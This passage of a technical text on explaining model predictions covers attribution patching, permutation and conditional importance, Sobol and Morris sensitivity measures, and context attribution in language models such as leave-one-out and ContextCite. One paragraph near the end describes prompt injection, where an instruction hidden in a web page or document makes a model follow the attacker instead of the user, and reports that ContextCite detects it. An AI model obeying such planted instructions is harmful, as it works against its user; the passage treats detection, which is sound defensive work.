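They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the model isn't linear, even the best linear function has some worst-case error, so every explanation, however accurate near the input, has an error at least that large in some neighbourhood. The theorem is almost immediate, but it means that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until the analyst has chosen a neighbourhood.

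Han and colleagues tested this with neural networks and simpler models on two tabular datasets, one with 20 features about countries for predicting life expectancy and one with 24 features about applicants for home-equity loans. They changed the features that each method ranked highest or lowest and measured how far the prediction moved. Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the test set features to zero. SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when the test added Gaussian noise. Picard and colleagues' later proof for linear models fits this pattern.

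Integrated gradients use only gradients, yet their results resembled those of occlusion more than those of SmoothGrad. The division between methods that compute gradients and methods that perturb inputs is therefore not the important one.

Han and colleagues' advice on choosing a method is more doubtful. They recommend methods that recover the model's own weights when the model is linear. For continuous data, this favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME over occlusion, which returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the example of the two investments, "1.05 and 10" would be a better answer under their rule than "$105,000 and $10,000". That suits a reader who wants to know the formula, but somebody who already has the formula and wants to know where the money came from needs the contributions.

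### Estimating removal effects from gradients

Researchers use gradients to estimate removal effects on a large scale in recent language models, mostly for components inside the model, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activations (the numbers it produces during a run) with those from a second prompt, and records the change in the output score. This is occlusion applied inside the model, with a replacement value taken from another input.

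The exact measurement needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using the first Taylor term:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient.

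Kramár and colleagues found that this estimate was better at locating the most influential components than every other shortcut they tried. They recommend ranking the components by estimated effect and then measuring the top ones exactly, to remove those that the estimate overrated.

Components that the estimate underrates are harder to find, and Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of underrating. One is saturation, which is common in attention heads. A head uses a softmax to divide its attention among tokens, and when nearly all of it goes to one token, the gradient through the softmax is close to zero. Their correction recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. The other is cancellation. If a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the reduction by 10% shrinks the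 estimate to 0.1, and the component drops far down the ranking.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the Taylor series' curvature term to the gradient estimate, which takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. They use the size of this term relative to the first estimate as a warning score. For x² at 3 with a replacement of 0, the estimate is −18 and the correction is +9, so the warning score is 0.5 and the corrected value of −9 is exact. When a function is fully saturated, both terms are zero and the correction doesn't change the estimate. For large changes, they therefore divide the step into several parts and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one, much as integrated gradients does.

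On models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, the corrections reduced the error by up to 82%. They need to account for the curvature of the whole network downstream of the component. Using only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations throughout a transformer, was an earlier suspected cause of the error. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing it from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate.

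Two other papers suggest improvements that need less computation. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), estimates that used gradients halfway between the two activations came close to the true effect at the model's readout. The halfway gradient gives the exact effect for x², where the gradient at 1.5 is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, and that a component's errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted its errors on another. A researcher can therefore measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates.

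The estimate can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of 0.09, which was not statistically significant. For one kind of altered instruction, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the exact effect was negative.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested a cruder use of gradients on small transformers with 20 components each. The models learned either to reverse or to sort short lists of numbers and were tested on longer lists. Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradients for their weights, which is not attribution patching, and compared this ranking with how much accuracy fell when he replaced each component's output with its average. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting.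 Across the ten sorting models, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

On sorting, gradients ranked many components in the early layers much higher than single removals did. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the individual results. That ratio compares the joint drop with the average drop for one component. If the components worked independently, the predicted joint drop would be the sum of their individual drops, so the actual damage exceeds the prediction by less than Ye's ratio suggests.

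Ye concludes that gradients overvalue redundant components. The joint removal also suggests that part of the disagreement between gradients and single removals comes from the removals, which Ye used as the standard. The components behave like the two inputs of max(x1, x2), so removing them one at a time understated their combined effect.

All these measurements concern components, not inputs, so the correlations don't show how well gradients would predict an occlusion map. The procedure Kramár and colleagues recommend could still be tried on a photograph, by ranking image patches by gradient and then occluding the highest-ranked ones. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect the ranking may have missed. The equivalent for a photograph would be to occlude some low-ranked image patches too, since a saturated feature would be among them.

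## Ranking features over a whole dataset

The attributions so far have mostly explained one prediction at a time. To decide whether to keep paying for its missed-payments data, the bank needs to rank features by their importance across all its applicants. The most common way to do this is to shuffle columns.

### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The method works for any model if the analyst knows the true outcomes.

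1. Run the model on cases that played no part in its training, and compute its average error.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each case gets another case's value. Leave the other columns and the outcomes alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and compute the average error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.
5. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.
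6. Restore the column and move on to the next.

*xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R software package, recommends the repeats in step 5 because a single shuffle adds noise. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, remove the randomness by giving every case the value of every other case in turn. This takes almost 100 million predictions per feature for a table of 10,000 rows, so they also offer a version that makes fewer predictions by swapping values between two halves of the data.

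They define importance as the error after scrambling the feature divided by the original error, so a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the error. In the loan example, the scores were exactly right, so the original error was zero and the ratio is undefined. Only the difference between the two errors can be used there. A ratio below 1 means the model does better with scrambled values, which can happen if it treats a feature as raising the outcome when the feature lowers it.

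*MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) found three definitions of mean decrease accuracy (MDA) in four popular software packages. Some measure the error of the whole forest, while others measure each tree's error separately and average the results. These versions can rank features differently however much data there is. One package also divides the result by its standard deviation, which can be close to zero for a useless feature and make that feature look important.

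### Shares of the output's variance

Sensitivity analysis has its own global measures, which Ilya Sobol proposed in 1993. They treat the inputs as random and ask how much of the output's variance each one accounts for. For a feature i,

first-order index = variance of (average output given feature i) / variance of output

total index = average of (variance of output given all the other features) / variance of output.

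The first-order index measures how much the output, averaged over all other features, varies as feature i changes. The total index measures the variance that remains when every feature except i is fixed. If the features are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference is the share of variance that comes from interactions involving feature i.

If f = 3X1 + 2X2 and the inputs are independent, each with variance 1, the output's variance is 9 + 4 = 13. There are no interactions, so the first-order and total indices are equal, at 9/13 for X1 and 4/13 for X2. For the product X1·X2, with both inputs averaging zero, the first-order indices are zero because the average output stays zero when either input is fixed. Both total indices are 1 because, when either input is fixed, the other still produces all of the output's variance on average.

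Now suppose the outcome equals 3X1 + 2X2 exactly, so the model starts with no error. After a shuffle of X1, each prediction is off by 3 times the difference between the shuffled value and the real one. The difference between two independent values with a variance of 1 has an average square of 2, so the squared error rises by 9 × 2 = 18. Shuffling X2 raises it by 4 × 2 = 8. These figures fit the formula

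rise in squared error = 2 × variance of output × total index,

which gives 2 × 13 × 9/13 = 18 and 2 × 13 × 4/13 = 8. Bénard and colleagues prove it for two of the three forest definitions, in the limit of large samples and with independent features. The third definition gives half as much.

The factor of 2 appears because the average squared difference between two independent draws from one distribution is twice its variance. With independent features, the real value and the shuffled value are two such draws, whatever the other features are. With correlated features they aren't. The real value comes from the range that fits the rest of the row, while the shuffled value can come from anywhere in the column. Bénard and colleagues show that the rise then has three parts:

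- the variance that feature i causes when it takes only values that fit the other features;
- the variance it causes when it takes any value in the column;
- the average squared gap between the mean outputs in these two situations.

If X1 and X2 follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the parts for X1 are 1.71, 9 and 7.29. They still add up to 18, but only 1.71 corresponds to the total index. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the last part, which grows with the correlation.

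### Rows that cannot exist

Shuffling is marginal replacement applied to a whole column, so it also produces impossible inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The published version, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

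They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had no effect, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent except the first two, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows, shuffled each column and ranked the features.

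With no correlation, all three models gave the correct order. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, although all five had the same weight. They also often ranked features 1 and 2 above feature 9, which had a larger weight. The linear regression still ranked the features by their weights.

This happened because of how the models behave where they had no data. Shuffling alone can't have caused it, since shuffling also ranks features by their weights when applied to the true formula. Hooker and Mentch demonstrate the problem with an outcome that depends only on x1 and a second feature, x2, that is closely correlated with x1. In nearly all the training rows, both values are low or both are high. For a shuffled row with a low x1 and a high x2, each tree in the forest predicts the average of one of these groups, depending on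 which features it happened to split on. Changing x2 therefore changes the forest's prediction, so x2 appears important although it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail differently. Networks trained on the same kind of data varied much more in their predictions in the regions without data, and this variation adds to the measured importance.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation and again found inflated values for the forest. But in their neural network, features 1 and 2 had about the same importance as they did without correlation. The distortion is therefore less certain in neural networks, and may depend on how they are trained.

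Borgonovo and colleagues also tested a linear regression with a term for every pair of features, using data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. With independent features and a perfect model, the increase could be at most twice the variance of house values, or about 169. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72, and the feature dropped from first place to a minor one. Shuffling affected the random forest much less on this dataset, probably because a forest can only predict averages of prices in its training data, whereas the regression's product terms can grow without limit.

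### Conditional permutation and refitting

The two main ways to avoid impossible rows are conditional permutation and refitting. Conditional permutation applies conditional replacement to a whole column. A common way to get plausible values is to predict the column from the other columns, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions. Refitting trains a new model without the column and compares its error with the original model's. Statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

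Adding a third feature to the example, so that f = 3X1 + 2X2 + 1.5X3, shows how the results differ. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. The table gives the rise in squared error.

| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column | 18 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Conditional permutation | 3.42 | 1.52 | 4.5 |
| Refit without the column | 1.71 | 0.76 | 2.25 |

X3 goes from last place to first because X1 and X2 can largely replace each other. The figures for conditional permutation are exactly twice those for refitting. Under conditional permutation, the real and new values are again two draws from the same distribution, so the total-index formula holds even for correlated features, as Borgonovo and colleagues prove for a perfect model. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) halves the result to remove the factor of 2.

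Each row of the table answers a different question.

- Shuffling measures how much worse this model would do if the column filled up with values from the wrong cases. If a software fault mixed up the bank's records, the impossible rows would be real inputs, and 18 would be the right answer for X1.
- Conditional permutation measures how much this model gains from information in the column that the other columns lack.
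- Refitting measures how much accuracy the bank would lose if it stopped buying the column and trained a new model. This is a question about the data and the training procedure. Fisher and colleagues object that it compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

The bank can't assume it is safe to drop several columns at once just because each has a low score from conditional permutation or refitting. The score is 1.71 for dropping X1 alone, 0.76 for dropping X2 alone, and 23.8 for dropping both. Hooker and Mentch point out that none of the single-feature measures shows such a joint effect, and suggest removing pairs of features and refitting.

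In their simulation, conditional permutation and three versions of refitting ranked the features in roughly the same order for all three types of model. They also trained a random forest on real data to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high with ordinary shuffling, but was quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because the month and the season carry much of the same information.

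An analyst can also use *relative feature importance*, a compromise included in *xplainfi* that draws values to fit a chosen subset of the other features. This is the same as ordinary shuffling when the subset is empty, and the same as conditional permutation when it contains all the other features.

Refitting can be slow and noisy. Bénard and colleagues simulated 200 features in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, and let one feature from each group affect the outcome. With 1,000 rows, a refitting method never ranked the five relevant features as the top five. They attribute this to the method splitting the data several times, which leaves less data for each step. The two shuffling methods they tested succeeded in 0% and 33% of runs, and their own method succeeded in 90%. Their method keeps the trained forest but ignores every split on the feature being measured,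 and recomputes the predictions from the training data. They also designed the simulation, and their method works only for forests.

### From the model to the data

Scientists often use these rankings to learn about the world, for example to find which genes affect a disease. But a model's reliance on a feature is weak evidence that the feature affects the outcome, because another model may be just as accurate without it. If two columns of the data are identical, a model can rely on the first completely, partly or not at all and be equally accurate.

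Fisher and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest reliance on the feature among all models of a given type whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's. If the highest value is small, an analyst can drop the feature with little increase in error. If the lowest is large, every good model of that type relies heavily on it.

They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They couldn't run COMPAS, so they studied models that predicted its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model of the type they studied relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

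Another approach is to test whether a feature adds any information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that conditional permutation correctly gives an irrelevant feature no importance if either the model or the sampling of plausible replacement values is correct. A correct model ignores the feature, so changing its value has no effect. With correct sampling, the new values fit the outcome as well as the old ones, so the average error stays the same even if the model uses the feature.

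*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that ordinary shuffling provides the second half of this protection only if the shuffled rows stay within the combinations of feature values that the data can contain. Otherwise, an irrelevant feature can appear important, as x2 did in Hooker and Mentch's forest.

It is harder to tell whether a small positive score is more than chance. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that standard t-tests are invalid for both conditional permutation and refitting. For an irrelevant feature, both the differences in error and their variance shrink towards zero as the model improves, and the test divides by that variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a valid test, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an irrelevant feature at the chosen level.

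### Average gradients and the Morris method

Gradients can also give a global ranking without requiring the true outcomes. Engineers whose simulations take hours per run often use a coarse version that Max Morris proposed in 1991.

1. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1 and pick a random starting point.
2. Move one input by a fixed step, and divide the change in the output by the step. This is the elementary effect of that input.
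3. From the new point, move the next input, and continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat from other random starting points.
5. For each input, report the average size of its elementary effects and their standard deviation.

With 20 inputs and 10 starting points, this takes 210 runs. The Morris method moves one input at each step, like the one-factor-at-a-time analysis that Saltelli criticised, but its starting points are spread across the whole input space, so it can detect interactions. For 3X1 + 2X2, the elementary effects are always 3 and 2, with no spread. For X1·X2, the effect of moving X1 equals the current value of X2, so it varies between starting points. A curved response to a single input also produces a spread, which the method can't distinguish from one caused by an interaction.

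As the step shrinks, the elementary effect becomes the gradient. Derivative-based measures average the square of the gradient over the distribution of the inputs. Sobol and Sergei Kucherenko showed in 2009 that such an average limits how large the total index can be. For independent inputs that follow a normal distribution, the limit is

total index of i ≤ variance of i × average squared gradient / variance of output.

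The limit holds because a function can't vary much if its slope is small almost everywhere. For 3X1 + 2X2, the limits are 9/13 and 4/13, which equal the total indices. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1/π² replaces the variance of feature i in the limit.

A small average squared gradient therefore shows that a feature is unimportant, but a large one doesn't show that it is important. Suppose f = X1 + 0.1·sin(50·X1) + 2·X2, again with variances of 1. The sine term barely affects the output, and the total indices are 0.20 for X1 and 0.80 for X2. But the average squared gradients are 13.5 and 4, which ranks X1 first. The limit for X1 is 2.7, which is uninformative because no total index can exceed 1.

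The limit also requires an output without jumps, so it doesn't apply to decision trees. Even with a smooth model, the analyst averages over a finite set of rows. Hooker and Mentch point out that if the output changes only at a threshold far from any observed row, the gradient is small at every row even though the predictions differ widely.

Borgonovo and colleagues tried an index based on slopes over short intervals, which keeps the altered rows close to real ones. In the simulation with ten features, it gave features 1 and 2 the same importance as the other features with a weight of 1, even at a correlation of 0.9. So it avoided the inflated values, but it didn't measure what each feature adds beyond the others. By that measure, the importance of features 1 and 2 should have dropped to about a fifth of its value without the correlation.

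### Sobol indices for a single photograph

Sobol indices assume independent inputs, but the pixels of a photograph are far from independent. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) therefore treat the mask as the input instead of the photograph. They divide one image into an 11×11 grid and independently give each of the 121 cells a random value between 0 and 1. A cell with 1 stays as it is, a cell with 0 takes on the baseline colour, and values in between fade it partly. The "dataset" consists of many masked versions of one picture.

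To estimate the total indices, the method draws two sets of 32 masks. For each cell, it copies the first set, replaces that cell's values with those from the second set, and records how much the model's output changes. The cell's total index is the average squared change divided by twice the output's variance. This is the shuffling formula with the model's own output in place of the true outcome. With 121 cells, the whole map takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 model runs.

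The first-order indices measure each cell's effect on its own. In a photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears affected the classifier's output mainly in combination with an eye, so they stood out only in the map of total indices.

Fel and colleagues compared their maps with others using the removal test that Petsiuk and colleagues had used for RISE, in which a lower score is better. On a ResNet50V2 classifier, their method scored 0.121 and RISE scored 0.127 with 8,000 runs. With only 492 runs, their method scored 0.151. Occlusion scored 0.350, worse than the 0.235 for removing pixels at random, and it also did worse than random on the other three networks. This suggests a problem with how they set up occlusion, so its score is a poor guide to how it compares with their method.

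Variance has no sign, so Fel and colleagues also tried giving each index the sign of the cell's occlusion effect. The signed maps located the right object more often than the unsigned maps in three of four comparisons on photographs with several kinds of object. They did worse than the unsigned maps in the removal test on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one object.

On film reviews with the BERT language model, the method scored 0.662, worse than the 0.531 for leaving out one word at a time (lower is again better). Fel and colleagues attribute this to their masks, which removed half of the words on average and therefore often deleted the words that decided the prediction. When they removed far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527. The model and the reviews were the same, so the ranking depended heavily on how much of the text the masks left in place.

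## Removing words, sentences and documents from a language model's input

Language models often have to answer questions from documents much longer than a film review. A shop might give a model twenty pages of policy and ask whether a customer can return a kettle. If the model answers "Yes, within 30 days", the shop may want to know which sentence the answer came from.

### The leave-one-out effect

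The documents form the *context*. The analyst divides them into *sources*, which can be words, sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. She keeps the response the model gave and compares its probability with and without one source:

effect of source s = log P(response | question, full context) − log P(response | question, context without s).

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this definition. If the response has a probability of 0.8 with the full context and 0.1 without the sentence on returns, the effect of that sentence is ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1. A negative effect means the response becomes more probable without the source.

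The analyst feeds the old response back in instead of generating new text, and the model gives a probability for each token given everything before it. The product of these is the probability of the response. That probability is tiny for any long response (fifty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.005), so the difference in log probabilities, which reflects the ratio of the probabilities, is far more useful than the raw difference. To explain one statement in the response, she adds up the log probabilities of only that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the response in place.

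A source can have a large effect on a response without supporting it. If the model misreads "30 days" as "80 days", removing the sentence containing "30 days" will probably make the wrong answer less likely. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *contributive* attribution for identifying the sources that caused a statement. Many chatbots print *corroborative* citations, which point to text that supports the statement and so would not include the misread sentence.

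In 2016, Jiwei Li and colleagues erased words from a neural network's input to see which ones its decision depended on. In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input and found that models often made the same prediction, with high confidence, when only a word or two remained and the text made no sense to a person. So a small leave-one-out effect doesn't guarantee that the shortened text still means anything.

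### Four ways to take text out

| Method | Positions of later words | Grammar | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | Shift forward | Often breaks if a word goes, usually survives if a whole sentence goes | Shorter |
| Put a mask or padding token in its place | Unchanged | Broken by a symbol that may have a meaning of its own | Unchanged if each token gets one mask |
| Block attention to it | Unchanged | Leaves a gap in the sentence | Unchanged |
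| Substitute something plausible | Unchanged if one token replaces one token | Usually survives | Unchanged under the same condition |

Deletion needs no access to the model's internals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it, but call it a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid it in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, partly because the text must then be tokenized again. Retokenizing matters mostly when single words are deleted, since the characters on either side of the cut can combine into different tokens.

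Deleting a whole sentence can also make the next one unclear. In the Cassini passage that Shilpika and colleagues used as a prompt, a sentence stating that NASA launched the probe in 1997 is followed by "It was active for twenty years". Deleting the first sentence removes the date but also leaves "it" referring to nothing, and the leave-one-out effect combines both losses. Documents are easier to delete because a prompt with nine search results is about as natural as one with ten, so deletion seems the obvious choice for them.

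An analyst who blocks attention to a sentence has to block it for the rest of the context as well as for the response. Later tokens in a transformer copy information from earlier ones, so if only the response is cut off from the sentence on returns, it can still get the 30 days from a later sentence whose tokens have copied them. The analyst also needs to run the model herself, because commercial services don't normally give users a way to edit the attention.

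Replacing the removed text with plausible substitutes, as in input marginalisation, keeps the input natural but can restore the evidence that was removed. It also works better for words than for sentences, because a model can list every token that might fill one position, but the sentences that might fill a gap in a paragraph are too numerous to list.

### Is a mask token neutral?

BERT, an older language model, was trained to fill in words hidden behind a special mask token, so its training data included that token. Most current language models are trained to predict the next token and have no mask token. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless replace words with a "mask" in the inputs to 50 open models, and claim that this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

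The list of tokens they used makes this hard to believe:

- For Llama 2 and Mistral, they used the token for unknown text. It is rare in practice, because modern tokenisers can spell out almost any string.
- For Llama 3, they used a reserved token that serves as padding. Padding fills up short inputs, and training normally ignores it.
- For most of the Qwen models and for OLMo 2, they used the token that marks the end of a text.
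- For two sizes of Qwen3, they used a padding token meant for images.

An end-of-text token in the middle of a question is far from neutral, because in training it normally separates unrelated documents. A model may well treat the words before it as less relevant to the words after it, so the measured effect of masking a word this way would include the effect of splitting the question in two.

Qin and colleagues prove that their explanation reproduces the model's output on every masked input. The proof is algebra on the recorded outputs and would hold for any mask token, so it doesn't show whether the choice of token affects the explanation. An analyst could check this directly by masking the same words with two or three different tokens and comparing the results. With multiple-choice questions, the analyst could also count how often the model picks each letter before and after masking, as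 in the measure of missingness bias.

Their comparisons between models may still hold. All the Llama 2 models had the same mask token, so a difference in tokens can't explain why the larger ones were less sensitive to the format of the prompt. But larger models might also be better at ignoring a strange token, and this can't be separated in the results from the effect the paper was meant to measure.

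### The cost of 200 sentences

Removing each sentence in turn from a 200-sentence context requires 201 passes through the model, one with the full context and one for each missing sentence. At 25 tokens per sentence, the model processes about a million tokens to explain a single answer, which may be only four words long. AtMan, which adjusts attention instead of deleting text, needs one pass per input token plus one. Lan and colleagues found that AtMan cut the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model from 7.5 tokens a second to 1.7, counting the response and its explanation.

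AttriBoT combines several shortcuts. Liu and colleagues tested them mainly on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with smaller Llama models as stand-ins.

| Shortcut | Saving in theory | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse earlier computation | Half the work | 1.6 times as fast |
| Remove paragraphs first, then sentences | For long contexts, up to the number of sentences per paragraph | Effect of a paragraph correlates at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects |
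| Use a smaller model | Ratio of the model sizes | Correlation with the large model's effects of 0.94 (8 billion parameters) and 0.88 (1 billion) |
| Use a smaller model to pick candidates, then the large one | About the same for long contexts | The top ten from the 8-billion model include 85% of the sources that stand out for the large one |

The first shortcut is to store and reuse the numbers computed for the text before the removed sentence, which introduces only rounding differences. A language model of this type computes the numbers for each token from that token and the ones before it, so removing sentence 150 leaves the numbers for the first 149 sentences unchanged. On average, this avoids recomputing half the context.

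The second shortcut works from coarse to fine. Suppose the 200 sentences form 20 paragraphs of ten. The analyst removes each paragraph in turn, which takes 21 passes. She then keeps only the four paragraphs with the largest effects and removes each of their 40 sentences in turn. These 41 passes cover a context one-fifth as long, so they take about as much computation as eight full passes. The total is equivalent to about 29 full passes instead of 201.

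However, the second step measures something slightly different. Suppose two paragraphs both state the 30-day limit. Removing either one changes little because the other still states it, so the first step may discard both. If only one survives, its sentence on returns looks essential because the duplicate is gone. The correlation of 0.97 shows that paragraph effects usually match the sum of their sentences' effects, but not what happens when two paragraphs state the same fact.

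The third shortcut feeds the large model's response to a smaller model from the same family and measures how the small model's probabilities change as text is removed from the input. This is open to the same objection as retraining, that the model explained is not the model that gave the answer. A large model may have learned a fact in training and hardly need the context, while a small one has to get it from there. The high correlations suggest that this was not a serious problem on HotpotQA, but its questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, were designed to have their answers in the context.

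Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, so explaining a response could take one-thirtieth as long as generating it. To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to find the few sources with unusually large leave-one-out effects, then checked how highly each fast method ranked them. For any given amount of computing time, some combination of their shortcuts did better than attention weights, gradients, text similarity and ContextCite on all three datasets. But ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce leave-one-out effects, so its lower score on this measure is not a fault.

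### ContextCite: random subsets and a sparse surrogate

ContextCite applies the idea behind LIME to a prompt.

1. Delete a random selection of sources, with each one equally likely to stay or go.
2. Feed in the original response and record its probability p.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better than a probability does.
4. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
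5. Fit a constant plus one weight per source, and use the weights as attributions.

The fit is a lasso, which minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the absolute weights.

The penalty λ pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 runs could not determine 98 weights. The lasso can work with so few runs because most answers depend on only a few sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and they usually found few relevant sources, even in long contexts.

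In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two runs, each on about half the text, were enough to identify two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer. These runs took about a sixth of the computation needed to leave out each of the 98 sentences in turn. The recorded outputs fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent, and removing both sentences had nearly the same effect as the two single removals added together.

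With only 32 runs, the fit can credit the wrong sentence. Ninety-eight sentences make 4,753 pairs, and by chance about one of those pairs will be kept or removed together in at least 26 of the 32 runs. The fit then has little evidence for which of the two deserves the weight. More runs reduce this risk, and the paper's results did improve with 64, 128 and 256 runs.

ContextCite can find repeated facts that leave-one-out misses. Suppose two documents state the 30-day limit, and the response has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is in the input and 0.1 if neither is. As with the maximum function, removing either document alone changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero. Random removal takes out both in a quarter of the runs, and with enough runs and a small penalty, each document gets a weight of about 2.2.

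Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the attributions by two measures:

- *Top-k drop* is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the k highest-ranked sources, with k set to 1, 3 or 5.
- The *linear datamodeling score* tests predictions for new random removals. For each one, the analyst adds up the attributions of the sources that remain. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities.

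The ContextCite paper tested statements generated by two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With only 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama but did badly on Phi.

ContextCite can at best tie with leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out measures that drop for every source and picks the largest. ContextCite has a built-in advantage on the second measure, because its weights come from random removals much like those in the test. The top-k drop for larger values of k is a fairer comparison.

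Prompt injection is a case where the part of the input that caused the response is known. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document to make the model follow it instead of the user. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten attacks and those found by automated search. This is a strong result, but an instruction that takes over the whole response is about the easiest part of a context to identify.

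### Words that count only together

A linear surrogate can't represent a phrase whose meaning depends on several words at once. Qin and colleagues use the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. They measure the *interaction* between two words as

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the output score with the other words masked as required. If the score for "beginner" is 4 with both words, 1 with "green" alone, 0.5 with "hand" alone and 0 with neither, the interaction is 2.5. For larger sets, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all the subsets in the same alternating way. The interactions, added up, give back the score of every masked version of the input.

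The formula gives a negative number for two documents that state the same fact, because the second copy adds nothing. Qin and colleagues therefore also use "OR" interactions, which count once if at least one member of the set is present.

Measuring every interaction means running the model on every combination of words, so the number of runs doubles with each added word. One of the questions tested, "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", has 13 words including the four options and takes 8,192 runs. No computer could run every combination of 200 sentences. But most interactions are close to zero, and the strongest 3% to 5% reproduced the model's outputs with very little error. Methods such as *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2026) use this sparsity to find the important interactions without running every combination, much as the lasso finds a few important sentences among 98.

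The interactions also depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. Qin and colleagues asked the same questions in five formats that differed only in capitals and punctuation, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In the animal question, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" stayed at about 0.6, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In their other examples, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two even when the answer stayed the same. Interactions among many words were the least stable, so analysts would do well to check them in a second format before reporting them.

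### Scoring the old response or sampling a new one

Leave-one-out and ContextCite both keep the original response fixed and measure how much less probable that exact wording becomes when parts of the input are removed. The model might write a different response to the shortened input. Each column of the table gives the probabilities of three possible responses.

| Response | Full context | Source A removed | Source B removed |
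|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, within 30 days" | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| "You have 30 days to return it" | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

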